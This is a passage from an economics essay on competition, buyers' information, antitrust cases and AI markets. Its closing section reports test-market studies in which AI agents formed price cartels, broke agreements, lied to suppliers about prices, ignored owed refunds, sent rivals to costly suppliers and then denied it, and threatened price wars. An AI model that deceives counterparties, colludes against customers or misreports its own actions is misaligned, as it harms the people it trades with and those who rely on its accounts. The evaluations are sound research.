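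Verifiability may have worked less well than expected because buyers have to work out what each seller earns from each treatment, whereas liability works even if they don't understand the seller's incentives. The experiment used simple treatments and rules that always worked as described. A real garage can argue that the car had another fault, and the owner may not think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Still, like the health inspector's check on the bakers, liability doesn't depend on a strong rival.

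### Charges that buyers overlook

Buyers don't look for some information that is easy to find. Someone who buys a cheap printer may not ask what the ink costs. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* explains why a competitor might not profit from pointing this out to win the customer.

Here is a simplified version of the argument. A printer costs $100 to make, and its ink costs $20. Manufacturers charge $80 for the ink and don't advertise the price. Half of buyers never think about ink and end up paying $80, while the other half know about it and get refills elsewhere for $30. Manufacturers make $60 on the ink of each unaware buyer, or $30 averaged over all buyers, so competition brings the price of the printer down to $70. They make no profit overall, as one would hope in a competitive market.

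Now an honest manufacturer offers the printer at $100 and the ink at $20, and tells everyone what its competitors charge for ink.

| Buyer | Cost from an ordinary manufacturer | Cost from the honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think about ink | $150 | $120 |
| Gets refills elsewhere | $100 | $120 |

People who ignore the advertisement buy a $70 printer instead of the honest manufacturer's $100 one. People who learn from it also buy the $70 printer, because they now know to get refills elsewhere. The honest manufacturer gets no customers from either group and has paid for an advertisement that teaches people to take advantage of its competitors. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

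The result depends on buyers having a good substitute for the expensive ink. If refills cost $60, an informed buyer would pay $130 with an ordinary manufacturer and would prefer the honest one. The result also depends on some buyers being unaware, because manufacturers would gain nothing by hiding a price if everyone assumed that unadvertised prices were high. But Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden charges can survive strong competition even when advertising is free.

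Buyers who don't think about ink pay $30 more than they would for an honestly priced printer, and the others pay $20 less. The remaining $10 is wasted, because refills cost more than the manufacturer's own ink costs to make. A stronger rival would not help the unaware buyers here, since the manufacturers are already equally strong and make no profit.

### A lead over rivals and a lead over buyers

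The garages and the printer manufacturers have no lead over their competitors, and their customers can leave freely. But these sellers know more than their buyers, who therefore can't tell when something is wrong. This can keep market discipline from working even when all sellers are equally good, whereas a seller's lead over its rivals weakens discipline by taking away customers' alternatives.

Even when customers notice poor quality, their leaving may not discipline evenly matched sellers. Hirschman pointed out that dissatisfied customers may simply swap sellers. If two garages each lose fifty dissatisfied customers a month to the other, neither ends up with less business. The customers keep looking for something better that doesn't exist, and none of them stays long enough to complain effectively.

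Making sellers more equal doesn't solve every problem. Buyers who can't judge what they get need clear prices, sellers who are liable for bad work, or advice from someone who understands the work and doesn't profit from selling it. For example, a second garage can give honest advice about a car if it charges for the inspection and isn't allowed to do the repair.

A firm's lead over its rivals can help it gain an advantage over its customers. Mehta's ruling says that Google made its text advertisements worse. It gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements, so they were less able to tell what they were paying for. It also stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an advertisement on searches related to the words the advertiser chose. A firm with close rivals would have risked losing advertisers by doing this, so Google's lead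 probably helped it gain an advantage over them. A leader's customers may also struggle to find good advice because, as with Hanson's AI advisers, anyone they could ask is behind the leader as well.

### Businesses that use several AI suppliers

Business customers of AI developers seem well protected against all these problems. They can connect their software to several models, test them on their own work, and send each task to whichever is best. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) found that many applications on OpenRouter used several models at once. New models also gained users quickly, and their usage settled within weeks. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so it probably attracts the customers who are most willing to switch.

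A customer that uses several models may still depend on each of them. A software company that uses one model to write code and another to answer customers' questions has two suppliers but may have no good replacement for either. It can threaten to leave a supplier only if another model could do the same task. Fradkin found that some new models mostly took usage from competitors, while others mainly attracted new users. He concluded that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices.

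*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a more recent survey of 237 individual users of AI chat assistants, found that 82% had used at least two models and 53% at least three. About 31% of Claude users (14 of the 45 who answered) had switched to it from another main model, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. Most people who switched to Gemini had come from ChatGPT, where many people start. The switching percentages are based on few people.

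The survey also suggests that many people use several models because they choose a model by task. But Claude users who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement. Either way, an individual can easily open another assistant in a new tab.

Switching models takes more work for a business, which has to check that the new model handles its work properly and may have to rewrite its instructions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that run open-weight models for customers, compared how many companies offered each model with how much customers used it. Popular models usually had many hosts, but at least one model, QwQ-32B, had a fair number of hosts and little traffic. The study lists the cost of migration and the testing customers have already done among the other influences on demand. Customers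 of an open-weight model can change hosts and keep the model, which should save much of that work.

Fast progress makes any one switch less worthwhile, because the customer may not save enough to cover the cost of testing the new model. Suppose an insurer pays $40,000 a month for a model that handles claims. A rival offers an equally good one for $30,000, but testing it on the insurer's claims would cost $100,000, which would take ten months to recover. New leaders and price cuts have come much faster than that, so the insurer may reasonably expect its present supplier to match the offer before then.

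If the insurer had already tested both models, it could move its claims to the rival within days, and its supplier would have to take that into account. Testing both means paying the switching cost in advance, and paying part of it again whenever either developer releases a new version. This is often worth it for a large customer. A small one may do better to rely on the large ones to keep the list price down, as the baker's ten allergic customers relied on the other ninety, but it would lose this protection if large customers got private discounts.

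A second model can also help a business judge the first by answering the same questions. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the leading model is right 95% of the time, and the two models make their mistakes independently. An employee examines every question on which the models disagree.

| How often the second model is right | Disagreements per 100 questions | Leader's mistakes among them |
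|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 23 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 |

If the two models are equally good, the employee finds one of the leader's mistakes for every two disagreements she examines. If the second model is right 80% of the time, she has to examine almost six to find one, and if it only guesses, she has to examine twenty. The check takes more work as the gap widens, but it doesn't stop working at any particular point. It assumes that she can tell which model is right. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, and she would miss those because the models would agree.

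## What antitrust law does about a firm that wins by being better

American antitrust law doesn't forbid a firm to be far ahead of its rivals, even when its customers can't leave or can't tell that they should. If everyone in town prefers the better baker's bread, she may sell every loaf at $5, even if the other bakery closes as a result. But she would probably break the law if she paid the only flour mill to stop supplying the other bakery, even though her bread is better.

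The main provision is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolise a trade but doesn't define "monopolise", so courts have had to work out how it differs from winning by being better.

### From Alcoa to Trinko

In 1937 the government sued Alcoa, which had more than 90% of the American market for new aluminium. In the appeals court's 1945 decision, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a firm may end up alone in its market through superior skill, and that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He still ruled against Alcoa, because it had kept adding capacity ahead of demand and so left no opening for newcomers. Many economists would call that ordinary competition, so the ruling fits poorly with Hand's own principle.

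In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court set out the test that courts still use. A firm breaks the law if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell had gained 87% of the market for alarm services that connect buildings to a monitoring station by buying competitors and agreeing with others to divide territory.

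In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court treated charging monopoly prices as lawful in itself, because the chance to charge them, at least for a while, leads firms to take risks and innovate. Under *Trinko*, the leader in the earlier pricing example may keep the whole 800 it earns by cutting its cost from 60 to 40.

The Court also held that a monopolist generally doesn't have to help its rivals. A narrow exception comes from a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. A company that owned three of the town's four mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. The company gave up sales to hurt a competitor, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) quotes a 2020 appeals ruling that rejected Comcast's claim that *Trinko* had ended such cases.

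These rules protect the next-best offer from sabotage but don't improve it. A court can intervene if the rival's cost is 60 because the leader bribed its supplier, but customers have no claim if the rival is just worse at making the product.

### What Europe adds

European law also allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse its position, and the treaty lists unfair prices as an example of abuse. In 2021, the European Commission got the drug company Aspen Pharmacare to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by 73% on average. Such cases are rare, partly because the Commission has to decide what a fair price would be, which an American court applying Trinko wouldn't have to do.

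The Digital Markets Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, imposes duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, whether or not they have abused their market power. Roughly, a company qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in yearly European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service such as a search engine or an app store with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above its competitors', and it must let people uninstall its apps.

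Rules set in advance save time, since the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove harm in each case. The main duties took effect in March 2024, and by April 2025 the Commission had fined Meta €200 million for how it asked users to consent to combining their data, as reported in Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank wary of intervention, prefers the American approach, in which courts develop principles case by case. It thinks European regulators tend to treat uncertainty about new conduct as a sign of danger.

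The thresholds measure size rather than a capability lead, so a developer with the best AI model but only a few hundred business customers would fall below them, while a much larger company with a mediocre search engine could easily qualify.

### Four cases against a leader

Four American cases show what happens when the government sues a company that has a good product and may also have excluded its rivals.

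| Case | From complaint to result | Time | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 to November 2002 | 4 years 6 months | Netscape had lost most of its users |
| Google search | October 2020 to September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | AI chatbots had begun to compete with search |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 to September 2026 | 3 years 7 months | Digital advertising had grown rapidly |
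| Meta | December 2020 to November 2025 | 4 years 11 months, no remedy | TikTok had become a major rival |

Microsoft feared that Netscape's browser would become a platform for programs that ran on any operating system. Windows would then have lost the advantage of having the most programs. Microsoft restricted what computer makers could install, made exclusive deals with internet providers and built its own browser into Windows. In 2001 an appeals court held much of this illegal, but didn't fault Microsoft for giving its browser away. It also overturned an order to split the company in two. Under the final remedy, computer makers could feature other browsers, and Microsoft had to disclose technical information that other companies' software needed to work with Windows.

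All this came too late for Netscape. Some people credit the case with leaving room for Google, because Microsoft could otherwise have steered users of its browser away from a new search engine. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

The Google search case was the government's first significant victory in a monopolisation trial in more than two decades, according to Mekki (2026). In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry but found that Google had illegally shut out competitors by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to be the default on new devices. Google denies this. According to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, the company argues that it won through hard work and innovation, and that the contracts left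 device makers free to promote Bing.

Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale* reports that he cited growing competition from AI companies such as OpenAI. Google had to give up exclusive contracts and share some search data with competitors, potentially including OpenAI, but it could keep paying for default placement. Work by Allcott and colleagues makes it doubtful that these remedies will shift many users, because in their model even making Chrome users choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share.

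Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that without a ban on paying for defaults, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google filed its last brief on 19 October 2026. Koenig's *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* (2026) summarises Google's argument as saying that the case targets dominance it had earned. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, it won't have to share the data.

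Google's advertising business raised the same problem of separating merit from exclusion. Google owns both the leading software that websites use to sell advertising space and AdX, the leading exchange where advertisers bid for it. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, but she refused in September 2026. Google must instead end the tie, let competing software receive bids from AdX on equal terms, and accept a monitor for six years.

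National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains why she refused. Under the Microsoft decision, a court needs a significant causal connection between a firm's illegal conduct and its monopoly to break it up, which is harder to show than the illegality itself. Lawful advantages, such as the many advertisers who use Google's other services, also helped explain AdX's position. This requirement favours a leader that illegally excluded rivals but was also better than them, because a court will take away less of a lead if more of it comes from merit.

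AdX charges websites 20% of each sale. The government's expert estimated that ending the rules that kept websites from setting different minimum prices on different exchanges would cut the fee to about 16.6%, roughly what rivals charge. On $100 of advertising, a website would keep $83.40 instead of $80. The estimate is a useful measure of how much exclusion can add to a price, though it is a forecast from one side's expert. Google says it will appeal, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

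Others doubt that rules about conduct will be enough. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) argues that the search and advertising remedies together do little to change Google's monopolies. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission thinks only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem. But Judge Brinkema wrote that selling AdX would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", and that distrust of Google couldn't justify it, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

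The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got no remedy against Meta. It claimed that Meta, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to stop them from becoming rivals. In November 2025 a judge found that Meta didn't have a monopoly, since people could also turn to TikTok and YouTube. The market had changed greatly since Meta bought the companies. Posts by friends now make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's news feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to Meta's figures in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

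The FTC has appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). TikTok's rise shows that a newcomer can weaken a leader faster than a court can. But it doesn't show that Meta's purchases were harmless, because Instagram might otherwise have competed with Facebook in the meantime.

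Even the fastest of these cases lasted about as long as the period from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, during which the lead in AI changed hands many times. A court that took this long to judge an AI developer would probably be ruling on a lead that had disappeared years earlier. If leads start to last much longer, the ruling will still be relevant, but customers will have spent those years without a good alternative.

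### Making a leader share what it knows

An older case offers some evidence that a remedy can help other firms build on a leader's knowledge. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, which ran most of America's telephones through its Bell System, did research at Bell Labs, and made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric. The government wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the subsidiary but required it to license all its existing patents to American firms, generally for free, and to stay out of most other industries.

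*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) counted how often other companies' later patents cited these 7,820 Bell patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. It compared this with citations of similar patents that the settlement didn't cover. Over the first five years, the settlement increased innovation that built on Bell's patents by about 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

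Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry at issue in the lawsuit. A new company could now use Bell's inventions to build a telephone exchange, but the local telephone companies that might have bought it belonged to AT&T and got their equipment from Western Electric. Sharing knowledge helped only where the firms that received it could also reach customers. The citations show that other companies built on Bell's work, but they don't measure how far behind Bell those companies remained.

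A fine works differently. In the earlier example, the leader's cost is 40 and the rival's is 60, and each firm's cost depends on the method it uses.

| Remedy | Price | Leader's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 800 | 800 |
| Fine of 500 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Licence at 10 per unit | 50 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Free licence | 40 | 0 | 1,800 |

The fine takes money from the leader but leaves the rival's cost at 60, so customers pay the same as before. A large enough fine may still deter the leader from doing something illegal next time. A licence lowers the rival's cost, so the rival can charge less and the leader has to match the lower price.

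The objection is that firms will stop inventing if they expect to have to share. Suppose the new method costs 600 to develop. A leader that expects to keep the method to itself would earn 800, so it goes ahead. If it expects to have to license the method for 10 a unit, it would earn only 500, so it never develops the method, and customers gain 800 instead of 1,250. The Supreme Court had the same concern in Trinko.

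The objection is more serious if firms expect the remedy. The 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents for free but let it charge reasonable royalties on new ones. Bell Labs went on to do important work for decades. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could recover much of its research spending through telephone charges, so it was under less pressure than most firms would be.

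Another case gives some evidence against the objection. During the First World War, the United States seized German patents and licensed them to American firms. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that the German firms whose patents were licensed later patented about 30% more. Perhaps the new competition made them try harder, as it does for evenly matched firms in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Few firms expect to lose their patents in a war, though, so this doesn't tell us how they would respond if courts regularly forced them to license their patents.

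For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be an order to license a model's trained parameters. That could close today's gap within days, but rivals would also need enough chips to run the model for their customers. If the leader had bought most of the chips, the order might do as little as the 1956 settlement did in telecommunications. The order would also give more firms access to any dangerous abilities the model has, a drawback that licensing telephone patents didn't have.

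### What AI developers could face in court

A developer whose models are two years ahead because of better research has done nothing illegal, and under Trinko it can charge whatever customers will pay. It can also generally keep its best model to itself, so Ajeya Cotra's proposal that developers should have to sell any model they use internally would probably need a new law. A developer would be in a weaker legal position if it had been selling its model to a software company at a profit, then cut the company off to help its own competing product, because a court might compare this to the Aspen case.

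Tying is another risk. Suppose that a developer's lead is worth $100 a month to a customer, so the developer can charge $100 more than its rival. If it also made the customer take its office software, which is worth $30 less to the customer than a competitor's, it could charge only $70 more. Tying therefore costs the leader money at first. It may still be profitable if the competing office software would otherwise have brought customers to a rival's AI model, much as Microsoft feared that Netscape would let programs run without Windows.

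Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) says that authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain are coordinating enforcement against AI bundling. PYMNTS compares OpenAI to Netscape because both were upstarts whose success provoked a large incumbent with many ways to reach users, but it points out that each use of an AI model costs money. A developer that gives away answers to drive out a rival therefore has to pay for every one, whereas Microsoft could give away another copy of its browser for almost nothing.

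Competition authorities can also challenge acquisitions, so some companies instead hire a start-up's staff and license its technology. Omar Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called such deals a "red flag" that a company was avoiding a merger review. ICLE (2026) disagrees, arguing that the deals mostly move talent and rarely have much effect on competition. This seems right for a typical start-up. But if the leader hires the only team that was about to catch up, customers lose as much as if it had bought the company.

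Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations exclusive access to Mythos Preview to find security flaws in their systems. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that this arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Singh worries that exchanging technical information and best practices might lead the more than 40 powerful companies involved to behave alike in other ways. She also thinks a court could see the project as a group boycott. Google can fix flaws in its browser before competing browsers get the same help. The security company CrowdStrike takes part, but smaller security companies don't, and it is unclear how Anthropic chose the members. Singh also says AI companies have exaggerated dangers before, citing OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, after which the large-scale harms it had warned of didn't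 follow.

A company may normally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's decision to sell to some firms and not others isn't a boycott by itself. Singh's boycott claim would be stronger if the members had agreed among themselves whom to keep out. Anthropic also put a model of the same class on general sale two months after the project began, which limited the head start, at least if the public version was as useful for security work. The information exchange is easier to attack because it clearly involves an agreement and some of the members compete with each other.

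Singh suggests review by the Justice Department rather than a ban. Companies in such a project would describe their plans to the department, which can reply with a "business review letter" stating whether it intends to challenge them. The department could attach conditions, such as limiting the exchange to security risks and setting an end date for exclusive access. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it quickly handled similar requests from medical suppliers that wanted to work together.

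### Agreements to slow down

A larger dispute began in September 2026. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He also wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the AI companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption, so the two sides may have been arguing about different things.

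If two bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, their agreement is illegal per se, which means a court won't consider their reasons. If the limit is part of a genuine joint project, the court weighs its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown by AI companies as a plain restriction of output. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own schedule, would carry much less legal risk.

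Good intentions may not protect a firm from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad, and that question was for Congress to decide. AI companies that blame a race between them for unsafe models would be making a similar argument.

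Officials from both parties have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since regulation could keep newcomers out. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

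These replies address only part of Amodei's proposal. Officials and lawyers often cite a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement covers technical warnings, not decisions about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Two developers can probably tell each other about a way to trick their models into helping hackers, but they can't safely agree that neither will train a larger model before June.

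Some lawyers think that even an agreement on the pace of AI development could be legal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. But Roger Alford, another former official, warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as collusion over quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for something similar. They had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required.

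Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made an argument close to Hanson's, that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. The argument depends on customers being able to recognise the danger and having another model to buy. It also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, for which Hanson wanted stronger liability.

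Companies have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines in December 2024, and the agencies hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral. Even new guidelines wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. One lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating a slowdown, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

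The gap between developers determines whether they need an agreement to slow down. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be in front, and no law stops it from slowing down on its own. If two developers are level, whichever pauses first risks falling behind, so they have much more reason to want an agreement, which could be illegal. Rough parity protects customers from high prices but makes it harder for any one developer to slow down.

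Congress could avoid this problem by setting the same limit for everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Developers could obey such a law without making any agreement with each other. Ferguson's concern about newcomers would remain, because a small rival may not be able to afford the tests and auditors that an established leader can.

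## How AI agents treat weaker agents in test markets

People have begun to let AI agents buy, sell and set prices for them. An agent may bargain with a better negotiator or compete for customers with an agent that runs a better business. Companies have tried both situations in small test markets where nobody enforced antitrust law.

### A better bargainer on the other side

In December 2025, Anthropic had its models trade the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and the employees couldn't step in.

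The same market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know this, or that only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met afterwards to swap the goods.

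Every market had the same goods, so Anthropic could compare an item's price under different agents. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the median price was $12. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 using Haiku and $65 using Opus. People using Opus also completed about two more deals each than people using Haiku.

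Adding up the two estimates gives the price for each pairing, compared with a deal between two Opus agents.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | −$0.23 |

Two Haiku agents would trade at almost the same price as two Opus agents. A weak agent therefore costs its owner money on a deal mainly when the other side has a stronger agent. But Anthropic assumes that the effects of the two agents add up, and it compares only two models, so its results can't show whether doubling the gap between the agents would double the weaker side's loss.

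The raw averages show a larger difference. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. But the two groups of buyers probably also bought different items, so the estimate for the same item is a better guide. Anthropic notes that even this estimate could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

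The participants may not have cared much about their losses. Someone who made five or six trades lost roughly $14 by having Haiku as her agent, and might still have preferred Haiku's results because they included a book she wanted. But a customer who can't see the loss, or doesn't mind it, has no reason to switch to a better agent.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't seem to help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference wasn't significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. This may not hold elsewhere, since people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed in another study Anthropic mentions (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025).

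The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Both models came from Anthropic, which charges more for the better one and benefits if people think it is worth the money. The goods were also mostly one of a kind. A Haiku buyer could walk away from a tough Opus seller, but couldn't get the same lab-grown ruby from anyone else. In a market for identical goods, a second seller would limit what the first could charge, however well the first seller's agent bargained.

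### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has built a market in which sellers compete for the same customers. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

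In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each gets its own score. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in the July 2026 round the models knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human names, so they couldn't tell which model they were dealing with. They could complain to a management office, which accepted the complaints but never acted on them.

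That round included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, 65 cents above the wholesale price of $1.50. The others agreed, but Sol immediately charged $2.14 and took its rivals' customers. Opus sold no water that night and matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

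Opus 5, which led the single-player ranking at the time, broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. But it didn't win the round. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

Two months later, three newer models competed without forming any cartels, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. The table compares what the models earned alone and against each other.

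| Round | Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five models earned less when they had competitors. In September, the best model, GPT-6 Sol, earned 56% more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but only 30% more in the Arena. Its lead over Grok 4.7 was 37% alone and 33% in the Arena. This fits the idea that rivals limit what a more capable seller can gain, but the Arena figures come from only four games, of which GPT-6 Sol won three.

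The September models formed no cartels, but they still lied to suppliers. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its present supplier had refused. The new supplier had no way to check the claim and matched the false price. Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught doing so. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made the number up on purpose.

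The test also leaves out most of what would discourage such behaviour. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the weekday, season, weather and price, but doesn't mention how the agent treated earlier customers. Opus 5 ignored refund requests it should have paid, and if customers keep buying anyway, it keeps that money without losing sales. The Arena also has no authority that acts on complaints, so it mainly shows what these agents do when price competition is the only check on them.

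### Who gains from a cartel

In theory, a large lead would make price agreements less attractive. The table uses the earlier pricing example, with a rival whose unit cost is 60, and shows the most that the leader and the rival could earn together if they compete and if they agree on a price.

| Leader's unit cost | Joint profit if they compete | Joint profit if they agree | Customers' loss from the agreement |
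|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| 40 | 800 | 900 | 350 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 0 |

Equal sellers gain the most from an agreement because they earn nothing without one. A leader with a cost of 40 already earns 800 at the limit price, so an agreement would add only 100 to share. When the lead is drastic, an agreement adds nothing because the leader already charges its monopoly price. Cartels are therefore a danger mainly among close competitors, and most agents in the Arena were fairly close.

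A leader that isn't that far ahead may still want to control its rivals, and some of the agents tried. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got its competitors to raise the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent them to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

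A leader can profit from sending a rival to a bad supplier because the rival's cost limits the leader's price. If the leader's cost is 40 and the rival's rises from 60 to 65, the leader can raise its price from 60 to 65 and earn 875 instead of 800. The higher price hurts customers even if they never buy from the rival.

Selling to a rival can work even better. In July, Opus 5 offered its competitors wholesale discounts, but only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Without that condition, the discount would have made little sense. Suppose a leader whose cost is 40 offers the rival goods at 58. The rival can then sell at 58, so the leader has to charge 58 too, and its profit falls from 800 to 756.

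With the condition, both sellers can earn more. If the rival promises to charge 70, the leader might sell 25 units at that price and sell the rival another five at 58. The leader then earns 840, and the rival earns 60, up from nothing. The customers' gain falls from 800 to 450.

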